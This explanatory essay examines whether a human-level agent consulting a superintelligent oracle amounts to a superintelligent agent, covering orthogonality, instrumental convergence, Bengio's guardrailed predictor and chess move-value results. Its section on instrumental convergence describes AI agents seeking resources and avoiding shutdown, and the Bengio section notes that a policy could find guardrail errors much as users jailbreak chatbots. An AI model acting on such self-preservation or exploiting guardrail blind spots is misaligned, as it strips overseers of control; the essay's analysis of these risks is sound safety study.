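# Would an oracle AI consulted by a human-level agent make a superintelligent agent?

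## Oracles, agents and two claims about intelligence and goals

An oracle AI answers questions but takes no other actions, such as sending messages, spending money or carrying out plans. The person or program that asked decides what to do with the answer. Researchers became interested in oracles because they look easier to control than systems that can act. Control matters because an AI far more capable than people would have great power to steer the future, possibly towards badly chosen goals.

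In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that if anyone could build a superintelligent oracle, a much less capable agent with almost any goal could consult it, and the two together would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. He used this to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Whether the argument succeeds depends a good deal on what "agent", "goal", "oracle" and "superintelligent" mean, and ordinary usage is too loose to settle it.

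### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcome. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it is not an agent, because it is not trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use this example in *Discovering Agents* (2022) and propose that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently and it knew about the change. This excludes the rock, which would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

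Their smallest worked example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese steps right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right fell to 0.1 and the mouse learned this, the two results would swap and the mouse would step left. It counts as an agent because it would make that switch.

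The example also separates three things that usually occur together in one animal: a goal (the cheese), an estimate of what each step would lead to (the 0.70 and the 0.30), and the ability to pick a step and take it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes the estimate among its conditions for agency, calling it an "outcome model", a representation of how actions relate to outcomes. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the mouse worked out the 0.70 for itself.

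Armstrong uses a rougher test, which he calls informal. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is presumably one of its goals. Like the mouse test, this test is based on behaviour, so a system can pass without being conscious or having its goal written down anywhere inside it.

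An agent's final goal is what it ultimately aims for, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it leads there. In Armstrong's example, someone with a gun to his head has the final goal of not getting shot. His instrumental goals become whatever the gunman orders, and he may pursue them in minute detail, but the gun has not made him any more or less intelligent. An employee who writes press releases he disagrees with because he needs the salary is in a milder version of the same position. An agent will drop an instrumental goal if it finds a better route to its final goal. G stands for the final goal, whatever it is, of the agent that consults the oracle.

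### Oracle AIs and Turing's oracles

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This restricts the system's output but does not specify how the system works or how good its answers are. Armstrong needed a stronger definition for his 2013 argument, so he described the oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, such as what a given policy or decision would probably lead to.

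An accurate oracle can still be uncertain. Asked about next week's coin toss, the best possible forecaster would say that heads has a probability of one half. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Yoshua Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true, given the data. Such a system can still be mistaken where there is little data. The paper calls it "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about. It distinguishes honestly predicting what agents and actions will lead to from being an agent that predicts in order to influence events. Whether a superintelligent oracle could lack goals of its own is disputed. Even if the predictor is not an agent, someone can still build it into a system that is one, a caveat in the proposal that bears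 directly on Armstrong's argument.

In computer science, the word "oracle" has an older meaning. Alan Turing introduced it in 1939 as an addition to the Turing machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes as a simple abstract device for investigating what can and cannot be computed. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also write down an instance of some fixed problem, enter a special state, and receive the correct answer at the next step. The problem can be one that no program solves in general, such as the halting problem, determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing declined to explain what the oracle was, beyond saying that "it cannot be a machine", as quoted in the article *Alan Turing*.

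An oracle AI, by contrast, is a machine that needs time and electricity to answer questions and learns from limited data. It can be wrong. It also takes open-ended questions about the world, whereas Turing's oracle answers only one class of mathematical questions. Armstrong adds a footnote to keep readers from confusing the two.

An oracle AI still somewhat resembles the oracles of computability theory. Computability theorists study how much a limited machine gains from a source of answers it could not have produced itself, and the gain can be large. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can settle questions that no ordinary program can, though it cannot in general determine whether other machines with the same oracle will halt. But such an oracle is correct by definition, and the machine's program specifies exactly how to use each answer. An oracle AI may be wrong, and a human-level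 agent may not use its answers well.

### Human-level and superintelligent

Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that matches or beats the average person at every task. Since some tasks need a body, he allows the definition to cover only those that can be done over the internet, such as composing ironic limericks and finding the best deal on a Halloween costume. A superintelligent AI would outdo the best human at every task, or nearly every one, which is a much higher standard than matching the average person. It would do better research than any scientist, write more successful novels than any author, and run a company better than any human manager.

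Both definitions measure intelligence by results. Armstrong judges a system by whether it can achieve its goals in varied and general situations, regardless of whether its internal process matches any theory of thinking. He says "efficiency" would be a better word and keeps "intelligence" only because it is established.

This way of measuring has a well-known formal version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, the agent replies with an action, and the agent's success in that environment is the expected total of its rewards:

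V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

They consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite. The agent is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything that has happened so far. They leave open how it arrives at those probabilities, and remark that the agent could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses their definition as one of the main candidates.

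Legg and Hutter also ask whether a library is intelligent, since it contains so much knowledge. They think knowledge is not enough unless it can be put to effective use for some purpose. An oracle does more than a library, because it works out new answers, but it raises a similar difficulty. Taken literally, Armstrong's definition of superintelligence covers running companies and motivating employees, and an oracle does neither. It can be superintelligent only in the narrower sense that its answers about the world are far better than any human's. The human-level agent can run a company, but only about as well as an average person. So neither is a superintelligent agent alone, but if only results count, the definition allows the pair to be one.

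### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, an agent could be brilliant or dim and still have almost any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

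He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This differs slightly from Armstrong's usage because it refers to the skill and not to its results, so an oracle could have a lot of it and achieve nothing with it. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so becoming better at the search gives an agent that counts sand no obvious reason to stop.

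Some people reject the thesis. Armstrong reports that people argue surprisingly often that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, and he cites András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Bostrom replies that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might reason superbly about means and ends but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. A critic would have to show that skill in prediction and planning brings that faculty with it. Bostrom's claim is also only about what is possible, and he notes that giving a superintelligence a particular goal may be far from easy in practice.

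Armstrong thinks that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside two excluded kinds. The first kind is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient might start out at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. The second kind is goals too complex for the agent to use. If writing the goal down takes five planets' worth of material, or checking what it is takes twenty years, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. Armstrong also asks only which combinations of goal and intelligence can exist, not whether agents can move freely from one to another. He focuses on high intelligence because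 it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's other thesis is that we can predict some things about a superintelligent agent even though we can't infer much about its final goals from its intelligence. Certain means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same ones. An agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, although it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't calculate anything while it is off. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips has reason to do both as well.

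Bostrom's list of such means includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He says the thesis holds for a wide range of goals and situations, and he names exceptions, such as when an agent lacks the technology to gather resources easily or when equally powerful rivals already hold them. The thesis is about agents with final goals, so it applies to an oracle only if the oracle has such goals.

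Bostrom argues that agents will usually want to become more intelligent. One of his qualifications is that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, which almost describes Armstrong's pair. He compares such an agent to the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

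### Two systems as one agent

The boundary of an agent is to some extent a matter of choice, so it may be reasonable to count an agent and its adviser as a single agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use an account on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that there is usually more than one reasonable place to draw the boundary. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing with it.

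Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would behave exactly as before, so on its own it fails their test for agency. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Armstrong is willing to treat committees and corporations as agents where they act like agents. Current usage is also broad. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that use tools as needed to achieve their goals, and an oracle could be one of those tools.

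We can therefore treat the human-level agent and the oracle as a single agent without much difficulty. The human-level agent supplies G and takes the actions, and the pair adapts to the world through the oracle's answers. But treating them as one agent doesn't settle how well they perform. The mouse needed only two estimates to choose well, and it would have done just as well if someone else had supplied them. An agent trying to bring about G in the real world faces far more than two options over a much longer time, and it has to understand the oracle's answers and act on them with only average ability. It is therefore still an open question whether the two together make a superintelligent agent.

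## The argument that an oracle and an agent add up to a superintelligent agent

Armstrong makes the argument in one short paragraph of his 2013 paper. Suppose someone builds a superintelligent oracle and attaches it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle about the consequences of various actions, then choose the one that best achieved G. He concludes that "the combined system would be a superintelligent AI with goal G".

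We can write down the rule that the human-level agent follows. Let A be the list of actions it asks about, and let P(G | a) be the oracle's probability that G comes about if the agent takes action a. The agent then takes

a* = the action a in A for which P(G | a) is highest.

The mouse on the icy floor followed the same rule when it stepped right because 0.70 is more than 0.30. If G comes in degrees, as profits and lives saved do, the agent compares expected amounts instead of probabilities. Following the rule doesn't take much intelligence, which makes the argument attractive. The hard part seems to be knowing P(G | a), which the oracle supplies.

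The human-level agent in the paper is an AI, but a person would also work, since Armstrong treats people as a kind of algorithm throughout. He had used the same construction in a draft he posted online in 2012. There, the human-level AI goes through possible actions, has the oracle check their outcomes and picks the best. Armstrong specifies in the draft that the oracle must answer hypothetical questions about the future as well as questions about the present.

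### Laplace's demon as an adviser

An earlier part of the 2013 paper has a more extreme version of the argument. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the complete present state of the universe and could calculate its whole future from the laws of physics. Armstrong turns this "demon" into a supercomputer with unlimited computing power, a decent grasp of physics and the ability to reason with probabilities. From outside the universe, it calculates the future and advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has some measurable goal. He calls the two together an "ultimate agent". He doesn't think anyone could build one, but his argument at this stage doesn't depend on that.

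Instead of the demon, the 2012 draft used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. A reader objected in the comments that AIXI can only maximise a reward signal that reaches it through its senses, and that nobody can simply give it a goal about the outside world. Armstrong accepted the correction and said he would see what he could rescue. In the published version, he ties AIXI to reward signals for measurable goals and adds the demon as another way to make the same point.

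The conclusion is close to trivial for the demon, but it needs several further assumptions for the oracle. If the demon knew the agent's goal, it could search through every possible action and name the best one, and an obedient agent would take it. The oracle in the later argument only forecasts what would happen if the agent took a given action, so the human-level agent has to think of the actions, compare the forecasts and decide. A real oracle would also need time to answer, unlike a machine with unlimited computing power.

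### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The oracle accurately forecasts the results of any action that the agent asks about.
2. A human-level agent with goal G exists.
3. The agent's list of actions contains a very good one.
4. The agent can tell which forecast best serves G.
5. The agent can carry out the action it chooses.
6. All of this happens fast enough for the action still to be worth taking.

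If all six hold, the pair achieves G about as well as a superintelligent agent in the same position would. If intelligence is a matter of results, then the pair is a superintelligent agent with goal G.

Armstrong states only the first two. He includes accuracy in his definition of an oracle, and he spends a whole section defending the claim that human-level agents can exist with more or less any goal. He argues that if we could build human-level AI, we could build one with any goal that some human being has ever had, and that there are ways to extend this to other goals. For example, a simple program could measure progress towards G and, when progress was poor, punish a human-level AI that cares above all about its own survival. The program would not need to be clever, because it would only have to check whether things were going well.

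The other four premises are unstated. The human-level AI "chooses" the best action, but Armstrong doesn't say in this paragraph where the list of actions comes from, how hard the comparison is, how well the AI acts or how long the process takes. He remarks a few lines later that any superintelligence has to design actions as well as predict their results. In his pair, the human-level AI has to do the designing.

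### An example: halving malaria deaths

Imagine a country where malaria kills 20,000 people a year. An agent of ordinary ability runs the national malaria programme with a fixed budget and a small staff. It wants to halve annual deaths within ten years, so G is 10,000 deaths or fewer in the tenth year. It thinks of three programmes and asks an oracle what each would lead to. The figures are invented.

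| Programme | Expected deaths in year ten | Probability of achieving G |
|---|---|---|
| New bed nets for every household every three years | 15,000 | 6% |
| Spraying houses with insecticide before each rainy season | 16,000 | 4% |
| Paying village health workers to test and treat fevers | 13,000 | 18% |

The agent chooses the health workers, which is a better decision than it could have counted on making alone, because it would not have known which of the three programmes would do most. But this gives only an 18 per cent chance of success. Suppose there is a fourth programme, which combines health workers in some districts with nets in others and changes an import rule that delays test kits until after the rains. It would give a 60 per cent chance. The oracle would have forecast this correctly, but the agent never thought of the programme and so never asked. The argument therefore depends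 heavily on the premise that the list contains a very good option, and whether an ordinary agent can satisfy that premise depends partly on how many questions it can ask.

Comparing the forecasts is easy here because G is a number. It would be harder if the agent wanted the country to be a good place to live, because it would have to compare long descriptions of different futures. Even with a number, the agent could ask about the wrong thing. If it asks about recorded deaths, the oracle may accurately forecast very few for a programme under which clinics stop keeping proper records, and the agent would need to notice its mistake.

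The premise about carrying out the action is less demanding than it looks. The agent asks what would happen if it launched the programme with its own staff and habits, so an accurate forecast already allows for the lorries it will send late and the district officials it will fail to win over. Clumsy execution lowers the best figure on the list without making the forecasts wrong. A brilliant health minister might have a 75 per cent chance of success with the fourth programme, where this agent has 60. The agent can also ask about smaller actions, such as which of three applicants to put in charge of transport, or whether a letter to the finance ministry should mention last year's overspending. An ordinary person can carry out these choices as well as a genius can. The agent therefore needs a course of action whose steps are simple enough for it to perform and good enough to matter.

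Speed is hardly a problem for a ten-year programme, where a week spent reading forecasts makes almost no difference. It matters more when the agent has to consult the oracle often. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), one of a series of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses how much human supervision would slow down a powerful AI. If the person only has to check in once a day, the delay is probably small. If the person has to understand every decision the AI makes about its own internal resources, everything could become very slow. An oracle and agent pair has the same difficulty if a person takes every step. The agent can take its time over this year's budget, but after a flood it may have two days to decide where to send its medicines.

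### Which tasks the pair would do better than the best human

Armstrong defines a superintelligent AI as one that does better than the best human at all or almost all tasks. Where there is no agreed scale, as with works of art, he would expect most people to rank its work among the very best. To apply this definition to an oracle and an agent working together, we have to go through the tasks and decide whom to compare the pair with.

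The comparison is not obvious, because a health ministry can do many things that no single person can, such as halving malaria deaths. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014), from the same reading group, raises a similar worry about Bostrom's use of the word "superintelligence". He seems to require a group to outperform existing groups, which is a higher standard than outperforming any individual, and Grace doubts that a threshold that varies by kind of entity is much use in the argument. One reader of the notes replied that Walmart and South Korea already have far more general problem-solving power than any living person.

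It is fairer to compare the pair with the best human in the same job, who has the same money, staff and legal powers but no oracle. Suppose the best health minister would choose a sensible mixture of programmes, run it superbly and have a 40 per cent chance of achieving G. Using an equally good oracle in both cases, the pair does better than the minister if the fourth programme is on the agent's list (60 per cent) and much worse if it isn't (18 per cent).

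The pair is very well suited to some tasks, such as dividing the agent's yearly budget among the country's districts. The agent has months to prepare, thousands of lives are at stake, and success depends mostly on knowing what each division would lead to. Human experts have to predict these results from incomplete surveys and rough models, but the agent can ask the oracle about one division after another and copy the best into a spreadsheet. Even the best human probably couldn't compete, as long as the agent thinks of some reasonable divisions to ask about.

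A live negotiation leaves the agent less time to consult the oracle. Suppose the agent meets a manufacturer to agree on a price for ten million nets. The manufacturer's representative makes an offer, waits a few seconds for a reply, and watches the agent's face. If the representative then proposes a lower price in return for a longer contract, the agent can answer with its own average judgement or ask for a break. It could consult the oracle through an earpiece, but it would still have to ask a question, listen to the answer and work out how to use it while the representative is talking.

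The agent can, however, ask the oracle beforehand how low a price the manufacturer would accept, which rival suppliers worry it, and how it would respond to a given opening offer. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company can respond only as fast as the employee standing there, but it may have spent months planning where to place employees and what to tell them to do, and it probably planned much more cleverly than any individual would have. The agent in the negotiation is like the employee. The pair may do better than the best human negotiator if the outcome depends mainly on knowing the manufacturer's lowest price, but probably won't if it depends on charm or on reading the mood in the room.

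Many of the tasks that Armstrong lists have both slow and fast parts. Running a company includes deciding which factory to build and answering an angry shareholder at a public meeting. Motivating employees includes designing a pay scheme and noticing that someone is upset. Research looks well suited to this arrangement, since the agent can often ask the oracle directly what an experiment would find. Writing the most successful novel looks much less suited to it. The oracle could forecast how readers would receive each draft, but if the agent is an average writer, even the best of twenty drafts might be dull.

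Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, sets a stricter standard for systems made of parts. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be made of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, among other things. But he excludes companies and the scientific community, because he doesn't consider them intellects and because they do many things much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

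The pair does better than the scientific community on this test, because the agent can always talk without consulting the oracle. The pair therefore never has to perform below average human ability. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly includes social skills, so average conversational ability isn't enough to meet it.

How much this counts against the pair depends on how we measure intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's formal model, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes, so a slow pair would lose nothing on their measure. In the real world, the people the pair deals with don't wait. If we judge the pair by how well it achieves a ten-year goal, the decisions that matter most are those that leave time to consult the oracle, and the pair could easily qualify as superintelligent. If we require it to beat the best human at nearly everything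 people do, it would fail whenever a task leaves no time to ask.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. These categories help in assessing a human-level agent that consults an oracle, because the oracle improves some kinds of performance much more than others.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes, is a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a falling teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet. Wilks (2019) objects that speed alone can't be enough, since calculators have done arithmetic very fast for decades and nobody thinks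 they are intelligent. But unlike a calculator, Bostrom's fast mind can do everything that a human mind can.

A person who consults an oracle does not have this kind of superintelligence, because they still think at the usual speed and also have to spend time asking questions. A human-level program on very fast hardware could be a speed superintelligence, and it might then manage the negotiation, because it could ask the oracle hundreds of questions between two sentences. But its speed would come from the hardware rather than the oracle.

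EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarises Bostrom's definition of the term as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system is especially good at work its members can split up and do in parallel. The oracle and the agent don't fit this definition, because there are only two of them and the oracle already makes far better forecasts than any human. The definition would fit better if the country had a thousand copies of the agent, one in each district, all with goal G and all consulting the same oracle. Armstrong uses a similar arrangement elsewhere in the paper, where a large committee of human-level AIs with goal G checks the actions of a superintelligence.

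A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. Such a mind can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the rest. Of the forms of superintelligence, this is the one the pair could most plausibly have. No human expert could accurately forecast the malaria deaths that would follow from each of a thousand programmes, ten years ahead, but the pair can base its decisions on such forecasts. It has this advantage only where the forecasts reach the agent in time and the agent can use them, so it could have quality superintelligence in the budget decision but may perform like an average person with good notes in the middle of the negotiation.

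Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but he thinks each could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. The oracle and agent can extend their reach modestly by hiring people. The agent can ask the oracle which available negotiator would get the best price from the manufacturer, then send that person to the meeting. With more time, the agent might use the oracle's answers to build a faster or more capable agent.

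*Superintelligence 15* reports that he also compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which act on their own in pursuit of long-range objectives. Each could more or less emulate the others, so they don't differ in what they could ultimately do. This supports Armstrong's conclusion in the long run, but it is weaker than his claim that attaching the oracle to an agent is enough, because emulating a sovereign could take much more work. In the meantime, a system that forecasts, decides and acts by itself would have an advantage over an oracle and agent working together, particularly in a fast contest. For example, a trading program that buys as soon as it detects an opportunity will usually beat an adviser who has to explain it to a client first.

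### Whether the ability belongs only to the oracle

Someone might object that the pair contains only a superintelligent oracle and an ordinary agent. If a man of average intelligence wins a lawsuit because he has a brilliant lawyer, we don't say that he has become brilliant. It seems equally odd to say that giving an average official access to an oracle creates a superintelligent agent.

Armstrong judges intelligence by results, so he would judge the man and his lawyer together, by how hard they are to beat in court. They are hard to beat even though the man knows no law.

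The malaria programme shows why it makes sense to judge the oracle and the agent together. The skill at prediction comes from the oracle, but the pair's effect on the country depends on both. If we replace the oracle with an ordinary forecaster, the programme becomes an ordinary one. If we replace the agent with an official who wants to reduce road deaths, the same oracle helps to reduce road deaths instead. If we remove the agent, the oracle still makes excellent forecasts, but nobody delivers any nets.

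In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency rests on affordances (the means a system has of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. They want to build a system with a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two. The oracle in Armstrong's pair could be such a system, and the human-level agent has what the oracle lacks, since the official has a budget, a staff and a goal.

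The objection is still right that the agent itself is no more intelligent than before, and if it loses its connection to the oracle, it is an average official again. But Armstrong's conclusion is only about the combined system. Someone who judges the combined system could still reject his conclusion, because the system might perform badly. An official who misunderstands the forecasts, or who asks about three poor programmes and picks the least bad, would achieve little even with a superintelligent oracle.

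### Bengio's proposal to make an agent from a predictor

Armstrong only needed his pair to be possible, because he was making a point about goals. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whose disinterested predictor is meant to be a safe kind of oracle, now proposes to build a very similar pair. In an interview recorded on 16 April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he told Wiblin that his presentations had focused too much on predictors that are not agents, when the world wants agents.

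Bengio would turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what he calls "agentic questions", such as how probable it is that a given action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Once you have an honest predictor, he said, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it", meaning a rule that determines which action to take in each situation. Wiblin pointed out that people had once criticized the plan because it seemed too easy to turn the oracle into an agent by asking which actions would accomplish a goal and choosing the one with the highest probability. Bengio agreed that this was basically what he had in mind, provided that the agent kept the predictor's safety properties.

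Armstrong's human-level agent follows the same rule, but without the safety goal. It looks for actions with a high P(G | a), whereas this system looks for actions with a high P(G and S | a), where S is the safety goal. A malaria programme that would halve deaths by spraying a chemical that poisons the drinking water would have a high P(G | a) but a low P(G and S | a).

The design also changes where the questions come from. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into "scaffolding", explicit code that calls the predictor and that people can inspect. The code passes each candidate action through a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the odds of specific harms compared with abstaining. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the prediction and can switch to a safer course. This arrangement doesn't need an agent of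 average human intelligence. For the full agent, Bengio would train one neural network both to estimate the probability of harm and to propose actions. The options would then no longer depend on what an ordinary agent happened to think of, which would remove one of the main weaknesses in Armstrong's version.

But a better source of options makes the premise about accurate forecasts harder to satisfy. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make some mistakes, and that a clever policy might find proposals about which the guardrail gives the wrong answer, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. Even an agent that isn't clever can find such mistakes by asking about enough options. Suppose the predictor is reliable about nearly all malaria programmes but wrongly gives a handful of useless ones a 90 per cent chance of success. An agent that asks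 about three programmes will probably not come across any of these, but one that asks about a hundred thousand and takes the one with the highest figure will very probably choose one of them. The oracle's forecasts therefore have to be accurate for the actions it rates highest, not just on average.

Bengio proposes two remedies. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answer was, so that the system could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. And developers would train the policy and the guardrail together, which would let them keep the policy away from actions the guardrail was uncertain about. This is a research plan, in which developers would build the guardrail first. Bengio said the agent would probably need as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than his nonprofit, LawZero, can pay for.

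The safety argument also does not restrict the choice of G. Bengio and colleagues aim to show that the predictor is very unlikely to cause serious harm through hidden goals of its own. They explicitly exclude harm by people who deliberately use an honest predictor for bad purposes. In the interview, Bengio said that someone could simply remove the guardrails.

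## Choosing by forecasts: how many questions the agent must ask

The malaria agent ended up with an 18 per cent chance of success because it asked about only three programmes, and the best one wasn't among them. An agent that asked about every possible programme would be certain to come across the best one. Whether an ordinary agent can do this depends on how many possible programmes there are and what it asks about each.

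This worry is older than Armstrong's paper. In the comments on his 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a system that generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by some criterion. He thought it absurd that such a system could exist for one criterion but be "mysteriously impossible" to build for every other. Another commenter replied that there was no mystery, because simulating actions and choosing the best gains very little per computation. The commenter said that even with 10⁴⁰ flops of computing power, probably enough for a superintelligent mind, such a system would still be dumber than a housecat at many tasks.

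The commenter added that only some problems have a shortcut from the desired result back to the action that produces it. For example, someone who wants the number that doubles to 3,174 can halve 3,174 instead of trying one number after another. Someone who has forgotten the code to a combination lock has no such shortcut.

The objection is about a single machine that has to make its own predictions. In Armstrong's pair, the oracle makes the predictions, so the agent can ignore how much computation each one takes. But the agent still has to ask the oracle about every option, and there may be far too many options for that.

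### Forecast questions and value questions

Suppose the malaria programme covers 50 districts, and in each one the agent must choose between bed nets and health workers. There are 2⁵⁰ possible plans, or about 10¹⁵. If the oracle answers one forecast question every millisecond, checking every plan takes about 36,000 years.

The agent doesn't always have to check them all. If the districts didn't affect each other, it could choose for each one separately with two forecasts, or 100 in total. But infected people travel between districts, and a nurse hired in one isn't available in another, so the best choice for one district depends on the choices for the others.

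A sensible agent would then start from some reasonable plan, change one decision at a time, and keep any change that improves the forecast. One round takes 51 questions, one for the original plan and one for each change. The method fails when two changes help only in combination. For example, if the agent hires health workers without changing the import rule, they have no test kits, and if it changes the rule without hiring anyone, the kits stay in a warehouse. Each change wastes money by itself, so the agent rejects both and never finds out that together they would save thousands of lives. It could also test changes in pairs, which takes 1,225 questions, or in threes, which takes 19,600, but testing every group of ten would take about 10 billion.

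The agent can avoid most of this by asking value questions, which are about how well G would be achieved after a stated action if every later choice were made well. The agent asks for the values of nets and of health workers in the first district, chooses the option with the higher value, and moves on to the second district. After 100 answers, which take a tenth of a second, it has the best plan.

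The agent needs so few answers because each one already accounts for every way of making the remaining choices. The first answer alone covers 2⁴⁹ plans. The oracle now has to do the search, or find a shortcut that makes it unnecessary. A value question also requires more of the oracle because it has to mention G, whereas a forecast question can be just about how many people will die. An agent that asks value questions is partway to asking for the plan itself.

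### What a chess novice could do with move values

In chess, for example, a player has roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position. Examining every line of play four moves deep for each side would mean looking at 30⁸ lines, about 656 billion, which takes 21 years at one per millisecond. A novice who can ask for the value of each legal move needs only 30 answers per move, or about 1,200 for a game of 40 moves. The novice has to know which moves are legal and which of 30 numbers is the largest, but needs no skill at chess. Plain forecasts would help much less, because an accurate oracle might well predict that the novice will lose whichever move they play now.

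Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built something close to this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the winning chances after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, the program uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating. It doesn't explicitly look ahead, so how well it plays depends entirely on how good the ratings are.

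The largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used for its estimates, was rated 2711 in that tournament. The network had therefore learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish's search finds.

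Some chess networks can play in more than one way, so we can compare the methods directly. A network can output a move at once, rate the position after every legal move and pick the best, or guide a search through many possible continuations. The first two rows below come from Ruoss and colleagues. The third comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which sets its scale so that the 2024 network again has a rating of 2299.

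| Network | Names a move at once | Takes the highest-rated move | Searches (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (2024 test) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | not tested this way |

In every row, choosing by move values scores between 92 and 215 points higher than naming a move at once. Searching adds more than 400 points on top of that because looking ahead corrects some of the errors in the values, and it would add nothing if the values were perfect.

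These programs' strength by human standards is less clear. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call them "master" rather than "grandmaster" level, because their high ratings come from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. They also tested how well a Chessformer network finds longer winning lines when it names its moves immediately. It solved 99.9 per cent of positions with a forced checkmate in one move, 77 per cent with a mate in four and 58 per cent with a mate in five. The network wasn't choosing by move values, which might work better, but the decline suggests that quick judgements of a position get less reliable when success depends on a long sequence of exact choices, as it often would for an agent with a ten-year goal.

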